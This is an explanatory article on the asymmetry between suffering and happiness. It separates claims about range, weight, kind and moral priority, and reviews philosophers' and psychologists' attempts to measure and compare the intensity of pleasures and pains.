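# Suffering and happiness: whether removing one and adding the other are comparable goods

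## What it means to call suffering and happiness asymmetrical

The asymmetry of suffering and happiness is a family of claims in ethics and psychology, all of which deny that the two are equal opposites. On the symmetrical view, taking away an hour of misery does a person exactly as much good as adding an hour of equally strong happiness. In the nineteenth century, classical utilitarianism adopted this view in its theory that people ought to bring about the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Practical decisions can depend partly on whether the two count equally, as when a health service chooses between a pain clinic and a sports centre, or a couple considers whether the joys in a child's life would make up for the pains.

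People who call suffering and happiness asymmetrical mean at least four different things, and an argument for one often does not support the others. Telling them apart requires a few definitions.

### Welfare, ill-being and the neutral point

Welfare, or well-being, is how well or badly a life, or part of one, goes for the person living it. This kind of value is called prudential value. A life can lack it and still be admirable in other ways. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, gives the stock example of the tortured artist, who makes beautiful things but is miserable. Moral value is value counted impartially, when judging whether one outcome is better than another. Moral and prudential value can therefore differ, as when someone gives up a holiday to nurse a sick friend and may make the world better while lowering their own welfare.

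Ill-being is the part of a person's welfare made up of things that are bad for them. Philosophers long wrote little about it, and Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, suspects that vocabulary is part of the reason. "Well-being" names both the overall state of a life and the good things in it, as if one word meant both a person's net worth and their assets.

Ill-being needs a theory of its own because a bad thing is more than the lack of a good one, as Woodard's definitions show. He calls a feature of a life neutral if it makes no difference in itself to how the life goes, though it may have good or bad effects. A feature is a good if the life is better for the person with it than with a neutral feature in its place and everything else the same, and a bad if the life is worse.

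Suppose for simplicity that pleasure is the only good and pain the only bad. Ash loves chocolate, but one day he loses his sense of taste and gets no pleasure from the chocolate. His day is worse than it would have been with the pleasure, but the loss adds nothing bad to it, since replacing the tasteless mouthful with something neutral would make no difference. Laila breaks her arm, and it hurts. Replacing her pain with something neutral would make her day better, so her pain is a bad, whereas Ash only missed a good.

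Laila's case also shows that a bad feature need not make a life, or even a day, bad. Woodard distinguishes the features themselves, the value they make up (ill-being for bads, positive well-being for goods), and the person's overall state, which no single feature determines. Laila's Tuesday may go well on the whole despite her broken arm if enough else in it pleases her.

Woodard admits a problem with the replacement test. Perhaps losing one's tranquillity just is being disturbed, so that the absence of this good brings a bad with it. No neutral feature could then replace tranquillity, and the test could not be applied to it. But the distinction the test draws is hard to do without. John Stuart Mill counted the absence of pain as good and the lack of pleasure as bad. Following Shelly Kagan, Heathwood (2022) replies in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* that these are good and bad only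 by comparison with the alternative. A "robust" bad is bad in its own right, and without robust bads no life, however wretched, could be worse than neutral.

The neutral point, or hedonic zero, is the level at which an experience is neither good nor bad for the person having it. Ole Martin Moen's *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* illustrates it with slices of bread. The first four are a pleasure to eat, the fifth and sixth are neutral, and eating more after the seventh hurts.

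### Feelings and verdicts

Pain in the narrow sense is a bodily sensation. Hawkins, in *Subjectivists Should Say*, distinguishes it from emotional pain and notes that writers on value often use the word for every kind of negative experience. This broad use obscures several differences. Heathwood lists nausea, dizziness, fatigue and an itch one cannot scratch, which are typically unpleasant without being painful. Suffering also includes grief, dread and humiliation, which may involve little or no bodily sensation. And some pain involves little suffering. A runner may relish the ache in her legs, and on Hawkins's account a pain that someone enjoys or values is not bad for them.

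The word "happiness" is looser than "suffering". According to Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* (2025), people use it to mean an emotional state in about two thirds of cases and well-being as a whole in the other third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) makes the same distinction, then describes several accounts of the state of mind. It might be a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, a person's whole emotional condition, or satisfaction with one's life. A person can be happy on one account but not on another. Someone in deep distress may keep so busy that most of her hours are pleasant, and break down in the occasional quiet moment. An artist may be wretched and still wholeheartedly affirm his life.

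Suffering and happiness are opposite feelings. Life satisfaction is closer to a judgment, and its opposite is dissatisfaction, which a comfortable person may express without suffering. Comparing suffering with life satisfaction is therefore likely to show a mismatch, but that mismatch is not evidence about whether bad and good feelings are equal opposites. Philosophers mostly debate the question in terms of pleasure and pain, the simplest case, and extend their conclusions to happiness and suffering.

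### Pain as negative pleasure

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gives the classic statement of symmetry in *Methods of Ethics*. He counts pain as "the negative quantity of pleasure", to be subtracted from the positive in estimating overall happiness. The subtraction requires a scale on which every pleasure and pain bears some finite ratio to every other. It also requires a way to weigh intensity against duration, and Sidgwick supposes that a weaker feeling would exactly balance a stronger one if it lasted long enough.

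Let P be the sum of intensity times duration over all of a person's pleasures, and S the same sum over all their pains. Their overall happiness is then P − S, so a pleasure of strength 3 that lasts two hours cancels a pain of strength 6 that lasts one. Sidgwick holds that equal amounts also "annihilate each other" in moral reckoning, where the sum covers everyone instead of one person. He conducts most of the discussion in terms of pleasure alone because he thinks whatever is true of it applies to pain "by obvious changes of phrase".

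A scale with positive and negative values also needs a zero. Sidgwick thought people must pass through zero whenever they go from pleasure to pain, though he did not insist that anyone ever feels exactly neutral. He did not think zero was the normal human condition, since in his experience a healthy person, free of pain and drudgery, gets frequent moderate pleasure from everyday activities.

Whether suffering and happiness are asymmetrical depends partly on how their amounts are measured. Sidgwick defines pleasure as a feeling that the person having it apprehends as desirable, and he measures its amount by its desirability. On that definition, equal amounts of pleasure and pain cancel by definition. The claim that they cancel could be false only if someone can measure how strong a feeling is without already judging how good or bad it is. Mathison thinks people can do this, though the problem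 is hard and Woodard is much less confident.

### Four differences

If we treat intensity and value as separate for now, someone who claims a *difference in range* accepts Sidgwick's subtraction and adds only that the worst possible pains are more intense than the best possible pleasures, so the negative numbers can be larger. Mathison gives the example of an hour's massage, which is pleasant but stops being so if it goes on long enough, whereas a burn from a match hurts and more matches only hurt more. He offers this as a fact about human beings and can imagine creatures built differently.

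A *difference in weight* means that a pain lowers welfare more than a pleasure of equal intensity and length raises it, so the total changes from P − S to P − wS, with w greater than 1. Mathison imagines that listening to the rapper Cardi B and stubbing a toe are equally intense, at +10 and −10. On the symmetrical view, someone who has both is no better or worse off than with neither. If w is 2, the pain lowers welfare twice as much as the music raises it, so this person would have been better off with neither.

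On the *difference in kind* view, happiness and suffering are not opposite amounts on a single scale, so what is true of one need not hold in reverse for the other. Suppose a man is happy in his marriage because he does not know that his wife despises him. Many people would say that this happiness does him less good than it seems to. But if another man grieves for a week over a mistaken report of his brother's death, few would say the error made his grief any less bad for him. Mathison makes a similar objection to the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who holds that happiness contributes to welfare only when the person is informed and autonomous. Mathison argues that this condition may suit happiness but does not suit suffering. Klocksiem (2010), in *Pleasure, Desire and Oppositeness*, observes that if pleasure and pain are individual sensations, it is difficult to understand how they could be opposites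 at all.

A *difference in moral priority* concerns what people have reason to do for one another. Suppose somebody with a free afternoon can either drive a neighbour with toothache to the dentist or take a contented neighbour to a concert, and each neighbour would gain the same amount of welfare. Anyone who thinks the toothache should still come first believes in moral priority, as Karl Popper did when he denied that suffering and happiness are morally symmetrical. Woodard poses the moral question about equal quantities of welfare rather than of pleasure and pain, so any extra weight that pain has for the sufferer is already counted, and moral priority is additional. Some people accept moral priority because they think ill-being makes an outcome worse by more than equal well-being makes it better. Others think only that the duty to relieve suffering is stronger than the duty to increase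 happiness, and make no claim about the value of outcomes.

### One difference without the others

These claims are easy to conflate, and Mathison warns about the most common mistake, which is to infer a difference in weight from a difference in range. Someone thinks of torture, finds no pleasure to match it, and concludes that pain counts for more, but the example supports only the conclusion that pain can be more intense. If pleasures ran up to 20 and pains to 100, a pain of 10 might still exactly offset a pleasure of 10. Conversely, the Center for Reducing Suffering argues in its *reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* that even if the best pleasures and the worst suffering were equally intense, they would not necessarily be equal in value.

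Mathison uses a case from the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve to illustrate moral priority without any difference in weight. A healthy young woman learns that she will develop one of two conditions, each equally likely. One would make it difficult for her to walk more than two kilometres, and the other would leave her bedridden most of the time. She can take only one treatment, and must take it before she knows which condition she will get. The first treatment would remove the mild impairment entirely. The second would ease the severe one, so that she could sit up by herself all day but would still need help to move around. People in surveys are generally indifferent between the treatments, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve infer that the two benefits are equally large for the person. They then imagine a group, half of whom will get the mild condition and half the severe one. Respondents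 strongly favoured the severely impaired, and would rather treat one of them than a few hundred of the others. Although the case compares the worse off with the better off, not suffering with happiness, it shows that a judgement about whom to help need not depend on the size of the benefit alone. Weight can also differ without moral priority, since an egoist might find that pain counts double in his own life and recognise no duty to relieve anyone else's.

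Suffering and happiness can differ modestly in kind, as when a condition applies to happiness but not to suffering, and still be given any relative weights. But if they differ so radically that no single scale can measure both, then "a pain as strong as this pleasure" has no meaning, and neither does the claim that such a pain should count for more.

### Who has to argue

In practice, symmetry has been the starting assumption, and Mathison remarks that its adherents rarely defend it. G. E. Moore objected to this in 1903, in "The Ideal", the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He granted that ethics would be far simpler if pain were exactly as great an evil as pleasure is a good, but denied that anyone is entitled to assume the truth is that simple. He thought pain was "a far worse evil than pleasure is a good". In his view, simply feeling intense pain is a great evil, while simply feeling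 intense pleasure is at best a slight good. He thought pleasure matters mainly because it adds to the value of other good things, such as the enjoyment of beauty or affection for a friend.

Moore's warning against assuming symmetry is not a reason to believe in asymmetry, and he based his own conclusion on examining cases. Mathison criticizes people on both sides for treating their position as self-evident. Simplicity might break a tie between two views that fit the cases equally well, but it cannot replace examining the cases. At most, a presumption can supply something like Heathwood's principle that if a thing is good for people, its opposite is bad for them unless there is some reason for doubt. That principle supports the claim that suffering is bad, but not any claim about how bad it is compared with how good happiness is. Believers in symmetry have to argue for their view of that comparison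 as much as their opponents do.

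## Comparing the intensity of pleasures and pains

Both sides need a way to tell when a pleasure and a pain are equally intense before they can argue about how much weight each deserves. This method must not rely on judgments about how good the pleasure is or how bad the pain is.

### Amounts of feeling

Woodard compares two pairs of outcomes for a man called Smith. Smith's welfare is −10 in outcome A, −1 in outcome B, 1 in outcome C and 10 in outcome D. Woodard asks whether the difference between A and B matters as much for Smith as the difference between C and D. Smith lives alone in each outcome, so nobody else's welfare affects the comparison. Woodard does not ask whether anyone should move Smith from −10 to −1 or from 1 to 10, because the answers might reflect beliefs about duty, or about the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

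If the numbers are amounts of prudential value, B improves on A by as much as D improves on C, since both differences are 9. Whether the two changes do Smith equal good is an open question only if the numbers are amounts of pleasure and pain. He then has nine fewer units of pain in B than in A, and nine more units of pleasure in D than in C. If pain has twice the weight of pleasure, B is better for him than A by 18, while D is better than C by only 9.

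Some definitions of "amount", including Sidgwick's, make equal amounts of pleasure and pain cancel automatically. According to *Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens, 2019), Jeremy Bentham counted a pleasure and a pain as equal if a man would as soon have both as neither. Derek Parfit, quoted in Knutsson (2016), calls a pleasure greater than a pain if we have reason to choose both over neither, as when someone puts up with the cold on a mountain for the view. Mathison thinks such definitions miss that a pleasure has a strength, which a psychologist could in principle measure without any view of what the pleasure is worth. He contrasts this with beauty, where it would be silly to ask whether an object's beauty becomes more valuable as the object becomes more beautiful, because "beautiful" is already a term of value.

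### Ways of matching a pleasure with a pain

Psychologists have a method that seems suited to comparing pleasures with pains. S. S. Stevens, in the 1950s, and later Linda Bartoshuk held that people can match the strength of sensations across different senses, for instance by adjusting a tone until it seems as loud as a drink is sweet. A person could match a pleasure and then a pain to a tone in the same way, and if the two tones were equally loud, the pleasure and the pain would be equally strong. If quantity is intensity times duration, as in Sidgwick's sums, Woodard thinks the method might identify equal quantities of pleasure and pain, at least for a single person.

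Bartoshuk wanted an outside standard because ratings on ordinary scales mean different things to different people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude* reports her view that women who have given birth have probably felt worse pain than any man has, so a woman who rates her pain at 4 on a hospital scale is probably in more pain than a man who gives the same rating. *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale with the Hedonic 9-Point Scale* (Snyder, Bartoshuk and colleagues, 2014) points out that a label for pleasure such as "like extremely" can also stand for systematically different strengths of liking in different groups. People can instead compare their feelings with something else, such as the loudness of a tone or the brightness of the sun, but *The Measurement of Pleasure and Pain* concludes that researchers still have more work to do.

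Matching feelings to the loudness of a tone is attractive for the question of weight because a tone's loudness is not a measure of its worth. But someone who matches a week of grief to a very loud noise may be judging how strong the grief was or how terrible it was, and we cannot tell which from the tone alone.

Thomas Hurka, whom Mathison follows here, suggests another way to tell whether a pleasure and a pain are equally intense, which is to compare how much of a person's attention each takes up. A slight ache is easy to ignore, while a bad enough pain makes it impossible to think of anything else. Pleasure can do the same. Tomasik (2015) reports in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* that Marvin Minsky observed that pleasure and pain both narrow a person's attention and push other goals aside. This measure is attractive because an experimenter could use it without asking anyone for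 a rating, for example by testing how much each feeling impairs someone's mental arithmetic.

Once a pain takes up all of someone's attention, a worse pain cannot take up more, so attention fails as a measure of intensity in the extreme cases that people most want to compare. This measure also fits some pleasures badly. A pianist absorbed in a difficult piece may give all her attention to the music and none to her enjoyment of it, and a comfortable evening at home may be very pleasant but hardly occupy the mind. If quiet pleasures take less attention than pains of the same strength, the measure will underrate them.

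Jamie Mayerfeld, who argues that suffering counts for more than happiness, asks only for what he calls a vague proportional measurement. A patient can say that one pain is much worse than another without saying exactly how much worse, even if the two feel quite different, like a headache and a sore heel. Mathison makes the same point about the pleasures of a back rub and of reading P. G. Wodehouse. He thinks people can also make rough comparisons between pleasures and pains. The pain of torture, to use Hurka's examples, is clearly more intense than the pleasure of eating a jelly bean. Mathison proposes building a list of pairs that match in intensity. Perhaps the pleasure of a morning coffee is as strong as the unpleasantness of cough syrup, and the pleasure of an orgasm as strong as the pain of a broken leg.

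People who can make the easy comparisons on such a list may not be able to make the hard ones. Everyone agrees about the jelly bean because the gap is enormous, and they would give the same answer if they were judging the importance of the feelings instead of their strength. To match an orgasm with a broken leg, a person would need to separate the two. Readers who disagree with Mathison's suggestion may not know whether they are disagreeing about strength or importance.

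A more exact proposal uses the smallest difference in pleasure that a person can notice as a unit. The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested this in 1881, and the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has developed the idea. A pleasure twelve noticeable steps above neutral would equal a pain twelve steps below it. Knutsson objects that Adam may notice twice as many steps of displeasure as Bob merely because he discriminates more finely, which would not mean that he suffers twice as badly. Tännsjö replies that classical utilitarians will happily accept that people of greater sensibility count for more, if pleasure and displeasure are what really matter. Even within one person, though, a step of pain may not be as large as a step of pleasure. Weber's law in psychology holds that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a fixed fraction of the stimulus, so someone who cannot tell 100 grams from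 105 will not be able to tell 200 from 210. If something similar is true of feelings, the steps get bigger as the feeling gets stronger, and equal numbers of steps need not be equal amounts of pleasure and pain.

### Whether value gets in first

Woodard has tried matching pleasures with pains by intensity, without much success. For example, he might judge that the pleasure of a warm bath at a certain temperature is as intense as the pain of being cold to a certain degree. But when he asks whether thirty minutes of each would make his life better, worse or neither, he has no confident answer. If he leans towards one, he suspects that he is judging the intensities by how good and bad the experiences are, when the test requires him to judge the intensities first. He allows that other people may be better at this, or that psychologists' methods may help.

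Knutsson (2016) gives an example of how values may affect comparisons of happiness and suffering. One person says that a researcher's joy at a discovery she has worked towards all her life is equal in magnitude to the misery of someone about to commit suicide. Another says the joy is nowhere near as great, and that it would take a heroin rush, or a happiness no human being has ever felt, to match the misery. Both may know all the facts about the two people, and Knutsson thinks their disagreement is at least partly about values.

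Edgeworth imagined a machine, which he called a hedonimeter, that would read feelings directly from the brain. It would not settle how the intensity of happiness compares with that of suffering, because someone would first have to decide when the suffering in one brain process is twice as great as the happiness in another. Knutsson observes that this is what we wanted to learn from the machine. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has studied how strongly different animals feel, found that no good objective measure yet existed for the intensity of pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

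Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, whom Woodard cites for a more sceptical view of measurement, mainly doubt that we can add up the feelings of different people. They show that a person's choices between episodes of feeling can determine which are good and which are bad, and the ratios between them, but not the size of the unit. If Eve's pleasure is 2 on her scale, it could just as well be 20. This doesn't matter if we are considering only Eve. But suppose one outcome gives Eve a pleasure of 2 and Adam a pain of 1, and another gives Eve a pleasure of 1 and Adam nothing. Subtracting pain from pleasure gives 1 in both cases. If we multiply Adam's numbers by ten, which is equally legitimate, the first outcome falls to −8 and is much worse than the second, which stays at 1. If we divide them by ten, the first rises to 1.9 and is better. Skyrms and Narens find that they can combine several people's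 pleasures by multiplying instead of adding, and can do something similar for pains, but they see no sensible way to combine some people's pleasures with others' pains.

Their scepticism therefore does not directly threaten the claim that a pain counts for more in the sufferer's own life, but their method does not support it either. Following Bentham, they put one person's pleasures and pains on a single scale according to what that person would choose, so equal amounts cancel by definition.

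Simmons, in *The Quantification of 'Happiness'*, goes further and argues that pleasure and pain do not belong on the same metrical scale, even for one person. If he is right, one pain may still be twice as strong as another, and one pleasure twice as strong as another. But Woodard's numbers for Smith would be like temperatures in one pair and lengths in the other, and the question of weight would not arise.

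### Whether the units were wrong

Suppose someone measures pleasures and pains, finds that it takes three units of pleasure to make up for one of pain, and concludes that pain has three times the weight of pleasure. A critic can reply that she got the units wrong. If it takes three units of pleasure to balance the pain, then the pain was also three units, and the two balance one for one.

Griffin (1979), in *Is unhappiness morally more important than happiness?*, suggested that in some situations, judging that an amount of happiness equals an amount of unhappiness is the same as being indifferent to having both. Hurka states a consequence of this on behalf of an imagined objector, without endorsing it, which is that if nothing psychological makes the pain more intense apart from its being more evil than the pleasure is good, then the symmetrical and asymmetrical views are the same view in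 different units. Toby Ord uses a similar argument against people who give suffering more weight than happiness. He sees no natural unit for both, so he finds it unclear what their view could mean.

Knutsson accepts much of this but denies that it favours symmetry. Someone who gives a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness equal weight needs a common unit just as much as someone who gives suffering more. This is a good reply to Ord, but it does not defend the claim that pain has more weight, because it leaves the two sides only the question of how bad particular pains are compared with particular pleasures to disagree about.

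Defending the claim requires a measure of intensity that does not depend on what people would trade. An ounce of gold costs far more than an ounce of silver, but anyone can use a balance to check that they weigh the same. Griffin's objection succeeds if judgements about trades are the only evidence of how much pleasure and pain there is, but fails if feelings can be measured independently, as weight can. Matching feelings to tones and measuring attention are attempts to do this. Each method is doubtful alone, but they go wrong for different reasons, so agreement between them would be some evidence that they were right. If a pleasure and a pain were matched to the same tone and disrupted someone's concentration equally, and the person still thought himself worse off for having had both, the critic would have to maintain that both measures had understated the pain. Mathison offers no such measurements,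 and relies on the fact that people seem to understand comparisons of intensity.

Rough comparisons of intensity may be accurate enough to support the claim that pain counts for much more than pleasure, but not the claim that it counts for slightly more. For example, a rough comparison might show only that a pleasure is between half and twice as intense as a pain. Needing one and a half hours of the pleasure to make up for an hour of the pain would then be no evidence of a difference in weight, since the pleasure might just be less intense, but needing ten hours would be.

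The critic also has to explain any change in the ratio. If mild pains balance mild pleasures one for one, but severe pains need ten times as much pleasure, no single correction to the unit will make both ratios one to one. The critic would have to say that the numbers people give to severe pains are much too low, and that the error grows with the severity of the pain. There is some evidence for this in the way people describe pain scales.

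### Finding the neutral point

Any measure that covers both pleasure and pain needs a point where one ends and the other begins. That point is easy to find in the bread example from *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, where the fifth slice gives neither pleasure nor pain. Lasting feelings, such as mild boredom or a vague sense of comfort, are harder to place.

A mistake about the neutral point can look like a difference in weight between pleasure and pain. Suppose that a feeling that a person calls neutral is really slightly unpleasant, at −1. He judges a pleasure five units above it and a pain five units below it to be equally intense. Their true values are +4 and −6, so having both leaves him worse off by 2, and he may conclude that pain counts for more than an equal pleasure. Comparing stronger feelings can reveal the mistake. If they are fifty units above and below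 the false neutral point, their true values are +49 and −51, and the shortfall is still 2. If pain really had twice the weight of pleasure, the shortfall would be 5 in the first case and 50 in the second. A false neutral point therefore distorts comparisons of mild feelings much more than comparisons of strong ones.

Skyrms and Narens describe a way of finding the neutral point that they take from Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin. It adapts a standard technique of decision theory, which works out how much people value prizes from their choices between lotteries, by replacing probability with time. An hour with forty minutes at one level of feeling and twenty at another is like a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the first and a one-third chance of the second. Choices between hour-long episodes give a scale with an arbitrary zero, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. But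 if episodes can vary in length, one can have no length at all, and its value must be zero. The neutral level is therefore the one at which an hour has the same value as an episode of no length.

To tell whether an hour is above or below neutral, one can ask whether the person would skip it if skipping it changed nothing else. Someone waiting for a bus who would rather skip the wait is below neutral, and someone who would rather have it is above. The method assumes that the order of feelings does not matter. Skyrms and Narens defend this assumption by arguing that changing the order of events usually changes the feelings too. For example, someone who eats dessert before the main course enjoys both differently.

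An example from Tomasik shows why the option of skipping is essential. He imagines a simple learning program whose rewards run from 0 to 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward 0.2 above it offsets a reward 0.2 below. If 1 is neutral, most of the program's experience, supposing it has any, is suffering. As long as every run of the program lasts the same time, adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change which run is best, so the program's choices are no evidence for either neutral point.

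Woodard raises the possibility that a life with only neutral features could still be good or bad, because being alive might have value of its own. Someone who believes that being alive is good in itself might refuse to skip a slightly unpleasant hour. If we took his refusal as evidence about his feelings, we would put the neutral point too low, which is the mistake that makes pain seem to have more weight than it does. A careful questioner would have to ask him about the quality of the feeling alone, and that brings back some of the difficulty of separating feelings from judgements about them.

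### Whether some pains have no matching pleasure

Even if pleasures and pains share a scale with a neutral point, the scale may extend further on the painful side, and Mathison argues that it does. He rejects what he calls pairwise symmetry, the view that every pleasure has a possible pain of the same intensity and vice versa. This view would be true if neither pleasure nor pain had a limit, or if both had the same limit. He sees some appeal in it, because it always seems possible to make a happy person a little happier with ice cream or a favourite song.

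In his main argument, he asks the reader to imagine the most intense pleasure possible, perhaps from sex or a drug, and then the pain of torture, which seems to him much more intense. He also asks the reader to start with the worst pain they have felt or seen and look for an equally intense pleasure. He thinks that beyond a certain intensity of pain, no such pleasure exists.

He supports this by claiming that pleasures reach a ceiling while pains keep mounting, as his massage and matches examples illustrate. Wine, sex, mountain climbing and Bach all eventually stop adding to a person's happiness. After enough gin and tonics, another one does not improve the evening and soon makes it worse. Combining pleasures will not raise the total forever either, because the number of pleasant things is finite. He thinks pain may also have a limit, but one far beyond the limit for pleasure.

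Mathison's massage and match examples are not directly comparable, because the massage prolongs a pleasure while the matches add more burning at once. A fair comparison would add further pleasures at the same moment, or ask whether a single burn gets worse the longer it lasts. Mathison himself mentions that victims of extreme trauma can become inured to it. That each source of pleasure runs out shows only that pleasure has a limit. The claim that this limit is lower than the limit for pain still depends on the exercise in imagination, and he concedes that the common intuition may merely reflect how little people can imagine.

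Gómez-Emilsson (2019), in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. He argues that people in an ordinary state of mind cannot imagine extreme bliss. He cites Buddhist meditators who describe an ecstasy in which bodily pain disappears, and people with a rare form of epilepsy whose seizures begin with overwhelming joy. Dostoevsky seems to have had this form of epilepsy, and a character in *The Idiot* thinks that a person would gladly exchange ten years of life for a few seconds of such joy. Few readers can check these reports against their own experience, and a willingness to give up ten years primarily shows how much someone values the joy, and only secondarily how intense it is. Much of what people say about torture has the same two limitations.

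Tomasik agrees with Mathison about human beings and other animals. He says that, for most people, no emotional event is so good that they would accept torture of the same length to have it. He favours Carl Shulman's evolutionary explanation, that an animal can lose all its future offspring in one event but can never gain as many. He therefore thinks other kinds of minds might have pleasures as strong as any pain. People probably would refuse the trade, but their refusal doesn't show whether the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures or whether pain carries more weight than equally intense pleasure.

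Gómez-Emilsson tried a method that sounds more direct. He paid people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name and rate the three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences of their lives. He removed answers that seemed to come from bots, which left 97 of 110. Among the pleasures, the birth of children came up 41 times and had an average rating of 9.19 out of 10, and falling in love came up 42 times and averaged 8.68. Among the pains, the death of a mother came up 11 times and averaged 9.4, and the death of a father came up 19 times and averaged 8.53. Childbirth averaged 7.94 as a pain, and migraines 5.36. Respondents' worst experiences were more varied than their best, with 124 kinds compared with 77. Gómez-Emilsson says the survey was not rigorous. He did not tell people whether to think of the best minute of their lives or the best month, or whether to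 consider bodily or emotional pain.

The averages are no evidence that the best pleasures and the worst pains are about equally strong, however careful the survey, because both ratings stop at 10. Suppose the best pleasures reach an intensity of 20 and the worst pains an intensity of 100. If people rate each experience against the extreme of its own kind, the best pleasure and the worst pain will both get 10, while a pleasure of 10 and a pain of 50 will both get 5. Anyone who took the last two to be equally intense would find the pain much worse than the pleasure is good, and might conclude that pain counts for more at the same intensity, when this pain is actually more intense. Mathison gives this as his reason for not using a scale from −10 to 10 to find equal pleasures and pains. The greater variety of bad experiences is not evidence of their intensity either, since a thing can go wrong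 in many ways without going very badly wrong in any of them.

Bounded scales may also give similar ratings to feelings that differ greatly in intensity. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who let insects sting him and rated the pain from 1 to 4, put honeybees at 2, harvester ants at 3 and bullet ants at 4, and has said that one sting at each level is worth about ten at the level below. People with cluster headaches use a scale on which 10 is supposed to be ten times as intense as 5. Gómez-Emilsson takes such remarks to show that the worst pains are many times stronger than moderate ones, and thinks the same is probably true of pleasures. If he is right about both, feelings rated 9.19 and 9.4 could differ greatly in intensity, and either could be the stronger. Schmidt's figure is open to Griffin's objection, however, because saying that ten bee stings equal one ant sting may be a way of stating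 a preference between them.

Ratings on a scale with one upper limit for both pleasure and pain would be better evidence. Bartoshuk and her colleagues use a general labeled magnitude scale. *Testing Links of Food-Related Olfactory Perception to Peripheral Ghrelin and Leptin Concentrations* describes two versions that volunteers used to rate smells. One measures intensity from 0 to 100, where 100 is the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind. "Strong" is at 35 and "very strong" at 53, which leaves nearly half the scale for anything more extreme. The other measures liking, from −100 for the strongest imaginable dislike to 100 for the strongest imaginable like. As with ratings out of 10, both extremes get numbers of the same size, whether or not they are equally far from neutral. The intensity scale could reveal a difference in range between pleasure and pain if people used it to rate the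 strength of both and the best pleasures never came near the top. They would have to rate the pleasure itself and not the sensation that produced it, since a powerful smell may be only slightly pleasant. A person who has never been in agony may also imagine too weak a sensation as the strongest, and so rate ordinary pleasures too high.

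## Whether a pain is worse for a person than an equal pleasure is good

Rough measures of intensity should be enough to detect a large difference in weight, and some philosophers think people can detect one by reflecting on their own lives. Mayerfeld argued in *The Moral Asymmetry of Happiness and Suffering* (1996) that suffering matters more than equally strong happiness, and he developed the argument in his book *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999). He was mainly interested in what people owe one another, but he began with choices that affect only one person, to avoid weighing different people's interests against each other.

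### Agony, anaesthesia and dread

Mayerfeld asks the reader to imagine a period of extreme pain, and then an equally long period of equally intense happiness "of the most glorious kind". He thinks the happiness would not make up for the pain unless it were much stronger or lasted much longer.

Mayerfeld also compares anaesthetics, which spare surgical patients agony, with an imagined drug that has no side effects and gives people a joy as intense as that agony. If pain is only as bad as an equal pleasure is good, the new drug would be as important a discovery as anaesthesia, but he thinks it would clearly be less important. Mathison adds that we should imagine one person who gets either the anaesthetic on one occasion or the joy drug on another, because if the drugs went to different people, a preference for the anaesthetic might only reflect a belief that those in agony should come first.

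Mayerfeld's remaining argument is that people can become indifferent to future happiness but not to future suffering. Epicurus taught that death harms nobody, because the dead are not there to experience it. His followers could therefore think calmly about losing their future happiness. By the same reasoning, death cannot benefit anyone either, even someone who faces only agony, and this is much harder to believe.

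The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines a torture victim who begs his torturer to kill him. The torturer, an Epicurean, replies that death is nothing to the victim, who will not exist when it comes. Mathison thinks Scheffler is making Mayerfeld's point more forcefully, but Scheffler instead concludes that if the torturer's reply is absurd, it is unclear why Epicurus's reassurance to people who fear death is any less absurd. On this reading, the example suggests that death matters to happy people as well as to tortured ones. Most people mind losing the rest of a happy life, so the calm of a few Epicureans is weak evidence about how much future happiness is worth.

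### What a difference in range can explain

Mathison agrees with Mayerfeld's conclusion, but thinks a difference in range between pain and pleasure could explain most of the evidence for it. If the worst pains are more intense than any pleasure, a reader asked to imagine a joy as intense as torture will imagine a weaker one. Suppose the torture has an intensity of 80 and the strongest joy the reader can imagine has an intensity of 20. Even if pain and pleasure have equal weight, it would take four hours of this joy to make up for an hour of the torture. The reader would correctly say that the joy must last much longer, but it wouldn't follow that pain has more weight.

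The drug comparison has the same problem to a smaller degree. Mathison finds surgery without anaesthetic horrifying to imagine, and notes that nobody seriously regrets the lack of a euphoria drug. But he compares anaesthesia to a financial hedge. An investor should be wary of an asset that can fall much further than it can rise, and a patient may want protection from agony for the same reason.

Anaesthesia also makes many operations possible, and anyone judging its value as pain relief has to set that benefit aside. People rarely miss a pleasure they have never had, so the fact that they don't miss a joy drug is not much evidence of how good the joy would be. A fairer comparison would use ordinary feelings. For instance, a dentist might offer a patient either an injection that spares her half an hour of moderate pain or a pill that gives her half an hour of equally strong pleasure next week.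 She may still prefer the injection, but the choice is less obvious than the one between anaesthesia and euphoria.

Mathison thinks range is least able to explain our dread of future pain, and he illustrates this with a variant of a case from Derek Parfit. In Parfit's case, a patient wakes up in hospital, unsure whether he has had his operation. The operation is very painful, and he has to be conscious for it, but a drug will make him forget it afterwards. Parfit expects everyone to prefer learning that the operation is over, though the patient's life contains the same amount of pain either way. In Mathison's variant, the operation causes extreme happiness, which the patient will also forget. The patient would now prefer to have the operation still to come, but he would be only mildly disappointed to learn that it was over, whereas in the original case he would be filled with dread to learn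 that the pain was still to come. To keep a difference in range from affecting the comparison, the reader can start with a happiness that is easy to imagine and then think of a pain that matches it.

The two reactions seem to differ in strength, but a person's reaction to when a feeling occurs is poor evidence of how much the feeling matters in his life. Parfit's case shows this, since the patient cares a great deal about the answer although the total pain is the same. *Pessimism about the Future* warns about this bias towards the future. Someone who survived torture and now expects a happy life is more likely to call his life worthwhile than someone whose torture is still to come, even if the two lives contain roughly equal amounts of torture and happiness. The paper suggests considering the experiences from the outside, without regard to when they happen.

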